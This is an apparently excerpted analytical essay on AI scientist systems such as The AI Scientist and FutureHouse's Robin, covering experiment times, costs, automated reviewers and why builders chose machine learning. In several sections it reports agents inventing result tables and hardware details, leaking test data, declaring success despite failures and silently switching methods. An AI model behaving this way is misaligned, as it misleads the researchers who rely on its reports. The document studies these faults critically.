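A tool that fails four times out of five may sound like a poor basis for that. But many GitHub issues concern large pieces of software, while a template was small and already worked. The system could also try again. If each attempt had a one-in-five chance and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in five would be

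1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

This is only an illustration, since real attempts are not independent. An error message makes the next attempt more likely to work, but if a task is too hard for the model, trying again doesn't help. Because each idea cost so little, the system could drop any that kept failing. With Claude, the system completed experiments for 83 of the 154 ideas.

Coding agents are far better now. In the *Athanor* study, four agents running Claude Opus 5.5 launched 500 jobs on a cluster of processors over more than four days, and only 26 failed, mostly because of errors in the agents' own programs. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Zhou and colleagues gave the agents starter code and a system that managed the jobs, and a job can finish without being good research. Still, the agents wrote their own programs for preparing data and changed one of the training methods.

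Gusev and Bernal Neira describe groups of agents that started from an empty code repository, completed a set of research notes in about a day, and drafted a paper within hours after that. The agents produced research faster than Gusev and Bernal Neira could review it.

Writing code that runs is probably no longer the main obstacle, at least in projects like this. In the *Athanor* study, the agents' clearest weakness was that they tried few different ideas. All four chose the same main source of training data within the first hour.

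### A protein experiment for comparison

The antibodies in the protocol by Díaz‐Galicia and colleagues are nanobodies, small antibody fragments derived from those of camels and their relatives. Researchers fix the target protein, lysozyme from hen eggs, to a sensor, pass the nanobodies over it in liquid, and use light to record how quickly they attach and come off. The protocol compares four versions of two known nanobodies and gives these times:

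| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Ordering the DNA | 1 week to 1 month, plus any delay in shipping or customs |
| Growing bacteria that make the nanobodies | 3 to 4 days |
| Purifying the nanobodies | 3 to 4 days |
| Confirming that they are the right proteins | About 3 days, plus any wait for the laboratory service |
| Measuring how they bind | More than 3 days, including a 19-hour run |

The work after the DNA arrives takes about two weeks. Díaz-Galicia and colleagues estimate less than a month for the whole project if the instruments are available, though a slow DNA order could extend it beyond six weeks. The method already works in this case, but for a new pair of proteins, researchers may need several more days to find suitable conditions.

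The protocol doesn't give a price, but *Accelerating protein design by scaling experimental characterization* (Qian, Milles and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap, fast way to make and purify hundreds of proteins at once. The team's supplier charges $0.07 per base pair of DNA (one "letter" of the genetic code) with a minimum of 300 base pairs, so the DNA for one protein costs at least $21. The DNA arrives in one to three business days, and the team has purified proteins 48 hours later, after about six hours of bench work. They say the usual methods often take several weeks for a few dozen designs.

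Training the final dual-scale program on all four datasets took about five minutes, which would cost about 29 cents at $3.49 an hour. The DNA for a single protein costs about 70 times as much, not counting wages, chemicals and equipment.

Qian and colleagues saved time partly by skipping a check. Laboratories normally isolate individual colonies of bacteria and read their DNA before making the protein, which adds several days. When the team later measured 863 of its proteins, 90% had the expected mass. That rate is good enough for screening, but a researcher would want to recheck a surprising result.

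The 48 hours would be hard to shorten much further, because the bacteria need at least 20 hours to grow and the last purification step takes about 15 hours for 192 samples. A batch of 192 proteins in 48 hours is still four per hour, which is impressive if the 192 proteins are already chosen. It helps less when each result determines the next test, because every new round takes another two days plus the wait for DNA.

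*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast between biomedicine and fields such as mathematics, where software can generate many candidates and check each one at almost no cost. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and often give only part of the answer.

### Thinking time and running time

The effect on a research loop is easy to calculate. Let h be the time spent thinking in one cycle, which includes designing the experiment, writing any code and analysing the results. Let r be the time the experiment takes to run. One cycle then takes

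T = h + r

If a language model does the thinking k times faster, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of

(h + r) / (h/k + r)

Suppose a person needs 10 hours of thinking per cycle and a language model needs one hour. The last column shows what would happen if thinking took no time.

| Running time | Cycle before | Cycle after | Speed-up | Speed-up with instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 h 10 min | 1 h 10 min | 8.7 times | 61 times |
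| 2 hours, the limit in The AI Scientist | 12 h | 3 h | 4 times | 6 times |
| 48 hours, the fast protein method | 58 h | 49 h | 1.18 times | 1.21 times |
| 2 weeks | 346 h | 337 h | 1.03 times | 1.03 times |

A language model that thinks ten times faster completes almost nine cycles in the time one used to take if each experiment runs for 10 minutes. If each experiment runs for two weeks, the gain is about 3%, and thinking even faster could not raise it much.

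Preparing a machine learning experiment mostly means programming, which counts as thinking time in the formula. A language model can shorten this time. Preparing the nanobody experiment means growing bacteria and purifying proteins, which counts as running time. A language model can plan that work but can't make the bacteria grow faster.

The 10 hours are an assumption. If people needed 100 hours to plan and analyse each two-week experiment, thinking ten times faster would speed up the cycle by 26%. The formula also leaves out the quality of thinking. A system that chose better experiments might need three cycles instead of six, which in a slow field would save far more time than faster planning. The first robot scientist, which chose yeast experiments, was an early example of such a system.

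### Large training runs

Many machine learning experiments are neither fast nor cheap, and the field's advantage in time and money shrinks at a smaller scale than one might expect.

The agents in the *Athanor* study worked on a language model that Zhou and colleagues describe as small, with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The model had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions or solve problems reliably, and the agents had to train it further to do both. In 104 hours they raised its average score on six kinds of task from 15.9 to 67.3, about the same as the 66.5 scored by the version that the model's developer had trained for those skills.

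The project cost about $11,800. Processor time accounted for $10,800 of this (3,086 processor-hours), and the agents' use of Claude made up only 9% of the total. By the agents' measurements, the score reached about 60 after $2,400 of spending, and the last six points cost about $8,000.

The agents spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs and 3.6% reasoning. A typical agent turn lasted four seconds, compared with 1.6 hours for a typical reinforcement-learning job, in which the model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Testing the result took another 26 minutes. Reasoning ten times faster would have saved about 3% of the total time, much as in the two-week example above.

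That comparison may mislead, because the agents were already fast. If people had needed ten times as long for the same reasoning, the project would have taken at most about a third longer. The agents' faster reasoning would therefore save a useful amount of time, but far less than a factor of 8.7.

In two other recent projects, computing costs roughly as much as the language model. In *AlphaLab* (2026), agents run campaigns of about 50 experiments on optimisation problems. *ResearchGym* (2026) tests agents on real AI research tasks, and one full run costs more than $300 in model fees and about $360 in processor time.

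Computing matters more in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), which follows an agent as it designs neural networks for about ten weeks. A typical run took about two and a half hours, but large final tests on images used most of the 2,400 processor-hours. Training and waiting for a free processor took up roughly 90% of the ten weeks, so the project took longer than the nanobody experiment would have, even with a slow DNA order.

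*MatHarness* (2026) applies agents to computational materials science, where the experiments are simulations of how electrons behave in a material. A language model can write and repair simulation code as it can machine learning code, but running the simulations took about 970 processor-hours, while the model fees were tens of dollars at most.

The table uses the same rate of $3.49 an hour for the computing in every project. The amounts are only a rough guide because the processors varied.

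| Project | Processor-hours | Computing at $3.49 an hour | Model fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, one diffusion run, 2024 | 96 | $335 | $250 |
| *AlphaLab*, one campaign | 48 to 192 | $170 to $670 | $120 to $200 |
| *MatHarness* | 970 | $3,400 | Tens of dollars at most |
| *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research* | 2,400 | $8,400 | Not recorded |
| *Athanor* | 3,086 | $10,800 | $1,074 |

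Running experiments in parallel helps somewhat. The *Athanor* agents kept several jobs going at once, so processors spent less than 1% of their time idle waiting for an agent. But the agents still had to wait for a result before they could build on it.

Machine learning researchers can also shrink an experiment by training a smaller network on less data and hoping that the finding still holds for a large one. Biologists do something similar when they study yeast instead of people, but they still have to wait for the yeast to grow.

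Some questions can't be answered by shrinking the experiment. Zhou and colleagues point out that people who compete to train a small language model quickly can compare their attempts by prediction error, but that the later training their agents did has no such shortcut. The only way to find out whether a training recipe works is to carry it out and test the model. Even before this later training, two models with similar prediction errors can have different abilities.

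## Can software judge whether a machine learning result is good?

Software can tell almost immediately whether a machine learning program ran and whether its score beat the previous one. It is much less reliable at judging whether a paper explains the score correctly or whether the result matters. The AI Scientist's dual-scale paper reports a working program and a better score, but it is weak on explanation and importance.

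| Question | What it takes to find out | The dual-scale paper |
|---|---|---|
| Did the code run? | Waiting for the program to finish or crash | Yes |
| Did the metric improve? | Comparing two numbers | On three datasets out of four |
| Is the explanation right? | Reading the code and running more experiments | Probably not |
| Does the result matter? | Asking other researchers, or waiting to see what they use | The automated reviewer recommended rejection |

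### Where automatic scores come from

Suppose a researcher wants a program to predict how many stars a viewer will give a film. She collects existing ratings, hides some of them, and trains the program on the rest. She then measures how far the program's predictions are from the hidden ratings. A common measure is the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. If the program predicts 4 and 3 stars where the viewers gave 5 and 3, the error is √((1² + 0²)/2), or about 0.71.

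The hidden ratings are held-out data. Without them, a program could get a perfect score by memorising its training examples. A benchmark is a shared dataset with a fixed task and metric, which lets research groups compare their scores. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) used a set of film ratings called MovieLens-100k to test The AI Scientist on recommendation programs.

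People had to watch and rate the films only once. Scoring another program then takes almost no effort, and the scoring software needs no knowledge of films. Two of Lu and colleagues' templates work similarly. The language-modelling template reports the network's prediction error on unseen text, and the grokking template counts the training steps until the network gets every unseen problem right.

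Software can check even more easily whether the code ran, so experiments that fail this way waste computing but don't mislead anyone. *CodeScientist* (2025), which describes another system that does research by writing code, reports that most failed experiments ended with a bug the system never fixed, with 32% reaching the limit on debugging attempts and 18% running out of time.

### Better scores that mean little

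A program can improve its score without getting better at the task. Lu and colleagues found that a few ideas on the language-modelling template gave the network access to part of the text it was supposed to predict, which lowered its error. In other cases, the system changed the metric and then compared the new figure with an old one as if they measured the same thing.

Reporting only the best of many attempts can overstate a result even when the software computes every score correctly. Suppose a system tries 20 versions of a program that are all equally good, and chance moves each test score up or down by about one percentage point. On average, the best of the 20 will score almost 1.9 points above the true level, so a paper that reports only this version will seem to show an improvement. Researchers usually avoid this by picking the winner on one held-out set and reporting its score on another.

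Sometimes the experiment does not test the idea. Beel and colleagues asked the system to study e-fold cross-validation, which saves energy by testing a model on fewer splits of the data than usual. The system planned to compare two, three, four and five splits, but its code always used two. It also never re-ran the standard method for comparison. The resulting paper made e-fold look more accurate than the standard method, which Beel and colleagues call impossible because e-fold can only save energy.

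Another of its papers claimed a more energy-efficient algorithm, but training time had fallen from 116 seconds to 115 and memory use had risen. The paper did not address whether the one-second difference could be due to chance.

### What the dual-scale paper got wrong

The text of the dual-scale paper is less reliable than its numbers. On the moons dataset, the KL divergence rose from 0.090 to 0.093, which is 3.3% worse, yet the paper calls this a "3.3% improvement".

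The paper also says that the experiments ran on V100 processors, but they ran on H100s. The system had no information about its hardware and made up an answer. It also guessed the version of its software library.

Mistakes like these are fairly easy to prevent. One line of code can check whether a number went up or down, and a log can record the hardware. Lu and colleagues had already fixed a worse problem. In an early prompt, they told the system to always include ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to see which ones matter. When it had not run any, it sometimes invented a whole table of results, so they told it to report only results it had observed, which solved the problem.

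The coding error is harder to catch. One layer was meant to expand each point from two numbers to four, and it did, but the next lines passed only the first two to the "local" network. That network received two mixtures of the original coordinates instead of four. The program still ran and the score on the dinosaur data improved, so neither automatic check revealed the error.

If the enlargement did not work as described, it cannot explain the gain. Lu and colleagues suggest that the program resembles a mixture of experts, a design in which several networks share the work and another decides how much weight to give each, but they say this needs more rigorous investigation. They compare the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not fully understand why it works.

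They also say that the automated reviewer partly caught the flaw, because it asked for more detail about how the enlargement affects the local network. That may overstate what it caught, since the review they print contains no such question, though another review in the set may have. The printed review criticizes the paper for not explaining its "autoencoder aggregator", but the printed code contains no autoencoder. The phrase may have come from the example review in the prompt.

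### The automated reviewer

Lu and colleagues built the 2024 reviewer on GPT-4o. The later version, which Yamada and colleagues describe, uses OpenAI's o4-mini and works like this:

1. A program extracts the text of the paper. The reviewer does not see the figures, the code or the experimental logs, and it cannot search the literature.
2. The model reads the paper five separate times with the same prompt. The prompt tells it that it is an AI researcher reviewing for a prestigious conference, and includes the review form of NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference. Each review lists strengths and weaknesses, gives scores for qualities such as soundness and contribution, rates the paper from 1 to 10, and recommends acceptance or rejection.
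3. The same model then plays the area chair, the person at a conference who weighs the reviews. The prompt tells it to be critical and cautious and to look for consensus, and it makes the final decision.

Yamada and colleagues compared these decisions with ICLR's actual decisions, since ICLR publishes both rejections and acceptances. They used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, which might have been in the model's training data, and a separate set from 2025, which could not have been.

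Plain accuracy would be a poor measure here. If a conference accepts two papers out of ten, a reviewer that rejects all ten without reading them is right 80% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of correct decisions on accepted papers with the share on rejected papers. The reviewer that rejects everything gets 0% on the first group and 100% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as expected from flipping a coin.

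Now suppose another reviewer accepts both good papers and four of the eight that the conference rejected. Its balanced accuracy is (100% + 50%)/2 = 75%. Its false acceptance rate, the share of rejected papers that it accepts, is 4/8 = 50%.

The human figures come from a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. One committee accepted 206 of these papers, and the other accepted only 99 of those. Of the 558 papers the first committee rejected, the second accepted 96.

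| Reviewer | Accepts, per 100 accepted papers | Accepts, per 100 rejected papers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | 48 | 17 | 66% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2017 to 2024 | 83 | 45 | 69% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2025 | 83 | 52 | 66% |

Yamada and colleagues conclude that the automated reviewer performs on a par with humans. The averages match only because the two make opposite kinds of errors. The human committee rejected about half of the papers that a second committee accepted, and accepted few of those the second committee rejected. On the 2025 papers, the automated reviewer rejected few of the accepted papers and accepted about half of the rejected ones.

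For a system that produces papers in bulk, false acceptances matter more than false rejections. Suppose it writes 100 papers and ten are good enough for a conference. If the error rates stayed the same, the automated reviewer would accept about eight of the good papers and 47 of the others, while a human committee would accept about five good ones and 15 others. Most of the accepted papers would be weak in either case, but the automated reviewer would leave people with nearly three times as many to read.

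The reviewer's strictness also depends heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 74% of the rejected papers. GPT-4o accepted only 3% of them, but it also rejected 88% of the accepted papers.

Adding an instruction to reject when in doubt cut o4-mini's false acceptance rate from 45% to 18% but raised the share of accepted papers it wrongly rejected from 15% to 41%. With the instruction, both error rates were about as good as human reviewers' or better. Yamada and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement and kept the original prompt. The stricter prompt looks better for screening out weak papers.

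The automated reviewer is hard to compare with humans because the human figures come from a different conference with different papers, as Yamada and colleagues point out. The test also measures how well the reviewer predicts a committee's decision, not whether the paper is correct. If two committees of experts agree on fewer than half of the papers that one of them accepts, their decisions are a poor standard for what matters in machine learning. Predicting film ratings avoids this problem because the viewer's own rating is the right answer by definition.

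### What outside researchers found

Beel and colleagues had a computer science student install The AI Scientist and write a template for it, which took about 20 hours. The system ran on GPT-4o, and its topic was recommendation programs that use less energy. It proposed ten ideas, and the team supplied two more as examples.

Coding errors kept five of the twelve experiments from running. Lu and colleagues, who built the system, had a similar failure rate in their own runs with Claude, where 63 of the 146 ideas that passed the novelty check got no further.

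The novelty check classified all twelve ideas as new, including micro-batching, a well-known way to train a model on a few examples at a time. It also passed e-fold cross-validation, which the team had supplied knowing that papers on it already existed. Semantic Scholar, the database the system searches, listed papers with the exact term "e-fold cross-validation", but the system's paper on the subject cited none of them.

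The seven finished papers had a median of five references, and four contained wrong or invented numbers. The automated reviewer rejected all seven, often because they used only one small dataset. The criticism was fair, though the template had supplied only one dataset. The reviewer did not mention the missing sections or the flawed experiments.

Beel and colleagues also gave the software ten papers written by people, five that a conference had accepted and five that it had rejected. The software rejected nine, including at least four of the five that the conference had accepted. (Their account of which paper the software accepted is inconsistent.) This fits the strictness that Yamada and colleagues measured for GPT-4o.

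Beel and colleagues' study was small, covering one topic and one dataset, and it used the model that finished the fewest papers in Lu and colleagues' tests. Beel and colleagues compared the output to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate in a hurry, but were impressed that each paper cost about $6 and took 3.5 hours of human work.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, built their own pipeline with newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the ideas and plans, and Claude Code, a coding agent, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. They started from more than 135 published papers, narrowed the resulting ideas to four, and asked the authors of the original papers whether the ideas were any good. Three of the four attempts failed. Trehan and Chopra describe six recurring faults:

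- The agents fell back on habits from their training data, such as outdated commands, even when the instructions said otherwise.
- They drifted away from the plan when the work became difficult.
- They lost track of earlier decisions and set new hyperparameters without looking up the planned ones.
- They declared success despite obvious failures.
- They knew too little about the field.
- They showed poor scientific taste in designing experiments.

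Drift from the original idea is especially hard for an automatic score to detect. One project was supposed to combine a planning method with a network that predicts how its surroundings will change. Training hit time limits after completing only 1% of its steps. The agent then switched to a simpler standard method, which it described as more efficient and in line with cutting-edge research. Such a program may well run and get a respectable score, but that score no longer measures how well the original idea works.

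The fourth attempt became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions. The paper had three AI reviewers and one human reviewer. One AI reviewer gave it a 6 and found no significant weaknesses. Another gave it a 4 and listed several, including a narrow scope and missing comparisons. The human also gave it a 4. Before submission, people had toned down the draft's overoptimistic claims. People, rather than the pipeline's own evaluation, had also ended most of the failed experiments.

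Four attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the faults also occur in other pipelines. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) cites several audits that found plausible papers by AI scientist systems can hide weak evidence, fabricated data or experiments that differ from the plan.

### Giving the reviewer the code

A reviewer who sees only the finished paper can't find many of these faults. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) measured how much better a language model detects them when it gets the code and the record of the run as well as the paper. The test covered four faults, and random guessing would be right half the time.

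| Fault | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an unsuitable benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Letting test data leak into training | 45.5% | 80% |
| Reporting a flattering metric instead of the relevant one | 49% | 73.5% |
| Testing many versions and reporting only the best | 53.5% | 70% |

Given only the paper, the model did little better than chance, and on leaked test data it did slightly worse. The AI Scientist's reviewer is also given only the paper. Yamada and colleagues withheld the logs to keep the comparison with human reviewers fair, though they suggest that adding them could improve the reviews.

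Machine learning results are easier for software to judge because the code and logs already exist and a second program can re-run the work. But even with everything available, the model was wrong between a fifth and a third of the time.

### Do newer models fix these faults?

Lu and colleagues expected in 2024 that many of the flaws would shrink or disappear as language models improved. Yamada and colleagues support this by pointing out that papers from newer models score higher, but those scores come from the same automated reviewer. They also concede that models may remain confidently wrong. Results from 2026 suggest that the prediction was right about code but only partly right about the rest.

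Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, reports all five of a series of consecutive runs. In each run, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose a question about how a new technology could help with a social problem, did the study on a laptop and wrote it up. All five runs produced a complete paper whose numbers a program could regenerate. In Beel and colleagues' test, only seven of twelve experiments ran. The two systems and their topics differ, but broken code no longer seems to be the usual cause of failure.

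Fujimura's reviewer, a different model, re-ran every study from its records. It still found problems of interpretation in the first drafts, which the agent then corrected. This is encouraging for the builders' argument, but the result depended on the reviewer's access to the code as well as on a better model. Outside AI reviewers, who read only the papers, judged all five papers to be at or near workshop level. No human reviewers took part, and one of the five was a pilot run that Fujimura decided to count after seeing three of the later results.

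Newer models have changed the novelty check in a less welcome way. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested several such checks using Claude Sonnet 4.6. A language model disguised each of 95 recent papers as a new proposal in four different ways, producing 380 copies that a good check should reject. The test also included 400 ideas that a language model had proposed and that researchers later pursued, at least in part, in papers the check could not see. A good check should let these ideas through.

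| Novelty check | Disguised copies rejected, of 380 | Later-pursued ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, first version | 380 | 52% |
| The AI Scientist, second version | 362 | 39% |
| CoI-Agent, another idea-generating system | 368 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov, built by Liu and colleagues | 367 | 1.5% |

With GPT-4o, the first version's novelty check passed all twelve ideas in Beel and colleagues' main test, though it had occasionally rejected ideas in their earlier trials. In Liu and colleagues' test, which used a newer model, it caught every copy but also rejected half of the good ideas. Unlike Beel and colleagues, they supplied the papers to compare against, so a poor literature search could not cause errors. They also had to add a final decision to the second version, which has no separate novelty verdict.

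All four checks in the table used the same model for the final judgement, so the large differences in the last column come from how the checks were designed. ClaimNov splits a proposal into a few claims and looks up the closest earlier claims for each. A small model rates how fully the old claims cover the new ones, and a stronger model then makes the final judgement. A proposal can therefore pass even if it builds on one old idea, as most good research does. When Liu and colleagues made ClaimNov reject any proposal whose central claim was old, it rejected 57% of the ideas that were later pursued.

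Even a good novelty check is little help in judging whether an idea is worth pursuing. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which ideas that a language model rated as more novel were less likely to match what researchers later did. In Fujimura's trial runs, the reviewers' main criticism was most often that the result followed from the definitions or from how the data were produced. Such a study can run without errors and produce the right number without adding any new knowledge.

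The choice of question also depends a good deal on small details of the instructions. In one trial run, seven of the agent's 15 proposed questions were about topics like storage, caching and compression. The instructions had limited the agent's storage, and Fujimura suspects the agent took its topics from its own working conditions. These observations were made during development, without controlled comparisons.

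Liu and colleagues' comparison of 400 ideas with later papers comes closest to an automatic test of importance, because the later papers serve as a kind of held-out data. But a language model had to decide which ideas matched those papers, and researchers often pursue ideas that turn out not to matter. The test also works only after other people have done the research, so it can't yet judge an idea that a system proposes today.

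## Did the builders choose the easiest field or their own?

Yamada and colleagues, who built The AI Scientist, write in their Nature paper that they focus on machine learning "as experiments typically occur entirely on the computer". But they were also machine learning researchers, and several had already worked on getting AI to improve AI. They would probably have started with their own field even if another had been easier to automate, so their choice is weak evidence about which field is easiest.

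### The stated reason

The 2024 paper is less explicit. Lu and colleagues wrote that they were focusing on machine learning for now, but that the method could serve almost any discipline, such as biology or physics, given "an adequate way of automatically executing experiments". They present this as a condition for moving to other fields, and don't describe comparing several fields to find the one that met it best. Another version of the Nature text by Yamada and colleagues has "where" instead of "as", which describes machine learning without giving a reason for choosing it. One word is weak evidence, though, and they clearly knew that running everything on a computer was an advantage.

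Machine learning experiments do run entirely on a computer, as the team says, but so do experiments in computational materials science and many in climate science and economics. The stated reason therefore explains why the team did not start with a wet lab, but not why it passed over other computational fields. Some simulations are slow, but a team could have picked small ones, as this team picked small networks.

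Yamada and colleagues also write that the same approach could work in fields where people run the experiments and return the data. So by their account, the need for a laboratory would not have ruled out biology, though a system that relied on people to run its experiments could not have been called end-to-end.

### People who could judge the output

The team's training was in machine learning. Metacast's *Sakana AI*, the notes to a podcast interview, describes three of the lead authors. Chris Lu had just finished a doctorate at Oxford on multi-agent systems and on meta-learning, in which programs learn how to learn. Robert Lange was finishing his in Berlin on evolutionary meta-learning, which improves learning programs by varying them and keeping the best. Cong Lu had worked on Intelligent Go-Explore, an earlier project that used language models for exploration. David Ha, a co-founder of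 the company, had led a Google research team in Tokyo, according to Sakana AI.

The builders needed a background in machine learning to judge their system's work. Lu and colleagues assessed their system's dual-scale paper using their own knowledge of diffusion models, which they had published on, though it was not their main subject. They say that finding the paper's real faults took some knowledge of the field.

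The workshop test needed even more of this work. According to the Nature paper's list of contributions, five of the eight authors read or evaluated the system's papers, and three of those five also checked the code. If the papers had been about yeast genes, the team would have had to find biologists to do this or rely on an automated reviewer that accepts about half of the papers a conference rejects.

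### An older ambition

Some machine learning researchers have wanted to automate their own field for decades. Lu and colleagues cite several, including Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks. According to his USI university profile, his main goal since about the age of 15 has been to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself and then retire. He told BCG in an interview that his first publication on the subject was his 1987 thesis. His later paper *Gödel Machines* describes a theoretical program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is useful.

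Schmidhuber is now Sakana AI's chief scientific advisor, but he is not an author of either paper on The AI Scientist. His work is evidence that the ambition existed in the field, but it does not show that he influenced the project.

Jeff Clune is a better link, because he is a senior author of both papers. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, argued that learned solutions eventually replace hand-designed ones. In computer vision, for example, researchers first tried to program the whole system by hand. They then designed only the features, such as edge detectors, and let software learn how to use them. From about 2012 they let software learn everything. Clune expected the same to happen to "the machinery of machine learning itself", and proposed an AI-generating algorithm with three parts:

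- It would learn the architecture of neural networks.
- It would learn the algorithms that train them.
- It would generate the environments in which they learn.

Clune thought this path was more likely than hand-built AI to reach general intelligence first, though he was highly uncertain. His proposal and The AI Scientist both aim to hand AI research over to AI. But The AI Scientist does not implement the proposal, because the proposal does not involve a program that writes papers.

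The project also grew directly out of work with this aim. According to Sakana AI's August 2024 announcement, the company had recently used language models to discover new objective functions for tuning other language models, and the results encouraged the team to try automating the whole research process. Chris Lu and Lange had worked on that earlier project. In the announcement, the company also recalls a standing joke among AI researchers that, after each big advance, all that remained was to make the AI write the papers. At the end, it invites job applications from people who want to make "the AI that improves AI".

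*The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, a later account by Sakana AI, lists The AI Scientist among the company's work on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better version of itself. The page advertises a new laboratory for self-improving AI, so the company had a reason to make its history look more consistent than it was. But Lu and colleagues had already written in 2024 that they wanted to use the process to produce self-improving AI, and that the system might do research on its own code.

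The builders had aims beyond self-improvement. The 2024 paper opens with the automation of science in general, and they hoped to extend the method to biology, chemistry and materials. Their first experiments also did little for self-improvement, because the system studied tiny networks that generated dinosaur drawings or imitation Shakespeare, not the large language models on which it ran. Still, wanting AI to improve AI is a reason to start with machine learning, regardless of how easy the field is.

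### Public code, public reviews and few permissions

Machine learning researchers publish a lot of their working material. The builders adapted all three 2024 templates from public programs, such as NanoGPT, which trains small language models. The advice on writing each section also came from a public guide, "How to ML Paper".

Lu and colleagues tested their automated reviewer against the public scores and decisions for 500 submissions to the 2022 ICLR conference. The test required rejected papers as well as accepted ones, and according to Yamada and colleagues, ICLR is the only major machine learning conference that releases all its decisions. The test therefore depended on one conference's policy, since the field as a whole is not especially open about reviewing.

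The reviews also affected what the system produced. Lu and colleagues say it writes papers partly because existing conferences provide a standard way to evaluate them. But the 2024 experiments did not depend on reviews.

The first system also needed no laboratory, biosafety approval or patients. This must have made the project simpler, but the builders don't give it as a reason for their choice. Lu and colleagues do warn that a system with access to a "cloud lab", where robots carry out biology experiments on request, could create a dangerous virus or poison before anyone intervened. They add that a system working only on a computer could create malware.

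The workshop test needed permission because its reviewers were human participants in an experiment. The University of British Columbia's ethics board approved the study, and the conference leadership and workshop organisers agreed to it. A similar test of a biology system would have needed the same approvals, plus any its experiments required.

### Builders who chose biology

FutureHouse, a San Francisco nonprofit, set out to build an AI scientist at about the same time and chose biology. In *Announcing FutureHouse*, Rodriques (2023) said it did so because biology is the science most likely to advance humanity in the coming decades, through medicine, food security and climate. The announcement also mentions that new techniques can test tens or hundreds of thousands of hypotheses in one experiment, so practicality played some part.

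The builders probably did not choose their field because it was easy. Rodriques and White (2025) recall in *Announcing Edison Scientific* that when they launched FutureHouse, they expected to need ten years to build agents that could do research even semi-autonomously. In an interview with Freethink, Rodriques described biology as probably the science with the most left to discover and the most information to integrate. He added that nobody can claim to do biology research without testing hypotheses in a laboratory, which is why FutureHouse has its own.

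The founders' careers fit their choice of laboratory sciences. Winn's *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* reports that Rodriques studied the workings of the brain for his doctorate at MIT. In January 2021 he founded a biotechnology laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute in London, according to the Allen Institute's *Sam Rodriques*. Andrew White, the other founder, was a professor of chemical engineering. He complicates the contrast because he also knew machine learning well and still built agents for laboratory sciences. FutureHouse's *Andrew White* lists his research on machine learning in chemistry and his leadership of ChemCrow, the chemistry agent.

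The same pattern may hold on a smaller scale. FutureHouse tested its system Robin on a disease that causes blindness, with people carrying out the physical experiments. Tran mentions in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that one of Robin's builders, Ali Ghareeb, is an ophthalmologist. Tran does not say this is why the team chose the disease, and it could be a coincidence.

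Ross King's group is a less clear case of builders choosing their own field. King is a computer scientist, but his team built Adam to study yeast. The team worked with biologists and had laboratory robots, so colleagues and equipment may influence the choice of field as much as a leader's discipline does.

Development times are weak evidence that biology is harder to automate than machine learning. Sakana AI started in July 2023 and released The AI Scientist 13 months later. FutureHouse announced its launch in November 2023 and Robin in May 2025, about 18 months later. The five-month difference means little because Sakana AI worked on other projects first, and FutureHouse built several separate agents before combining three of them into Robin. A more useful difference is the work people still had to do, which for Robin included the bench work.

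### How much the choice should change anyone's mind

A simple calculation shows why the builders' background matters. The percentages are invented for illustration.

Suppose that, before hearing what the builders chose, someone gives even odds that machine learning is the easiest field to automate. Imagine 200 possible worlds, with machine learning the easiest field in 100 of them and some other field the easiest in the other 100. If builders choose machine learning 95% of the time when it is easiest, they choose it in 95 of the first 100 worlds. If they are so attached to it that they choose it 80% of the time even when it is not easiest, they also choose it in 80 of the second 100. The probability that it is easiest, given that they chose it, is then

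95 / (95 + 80) ≈ 0.54

Their choice has moved the estimate only from 50% to 54%. The result depends heavily on how often builders would choose the field when it is not the easiest:

| Chance of choosing machine learning when another field is easier | Probability that it is easiest, given the choice |
|---|---|
| 80% | 54% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 20% | 83% |

The bottom row describes a team that had no ties to any field, surveyed them all, and chose the one that looked easiest to automate. The top row is a much better description of the team that built The AI Scientist. Even odds are also a generous starting point when there are dozens of fields. If the starting probability is 10%, the same 80% figure raises it only to about 12%.

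The later machine learning systems are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the teams did not choose their field independently. Many had similar training, and all of them could start from The AI Scientist's published code. Starting from even odds and using the 80% figure, five independent choices would have raised the probability to about 70%.

The calculation also assumes that builders know which field is easiest. FutureHouse's founders expected to wait ten years for semi-autonomous agents but had Robin in less than two, so even well-informed builders can badly misjudge how hard a field is to automate. Such mistakes make a team's choice of field even weaker evidence that the field is the easiest. A team that switched to machine learning because automation had stalled in its own field, and then succeeded, would provide much stronger evidence, but none of these teams reports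 doing so.

### Choosing a field and closing the loop

The builders' backgrounds and aims best explain why they chose machine learning over other computational fields, but they don't explain why the system could run its experiments without people. A wet-lab version in 2024 would have needed a person or a capable robot to handle the cells, however much the builders wanted AI to improve AI. FutureHouse had capable agents and a strong commitment to automation, but people still did the bench work for its Robin system.

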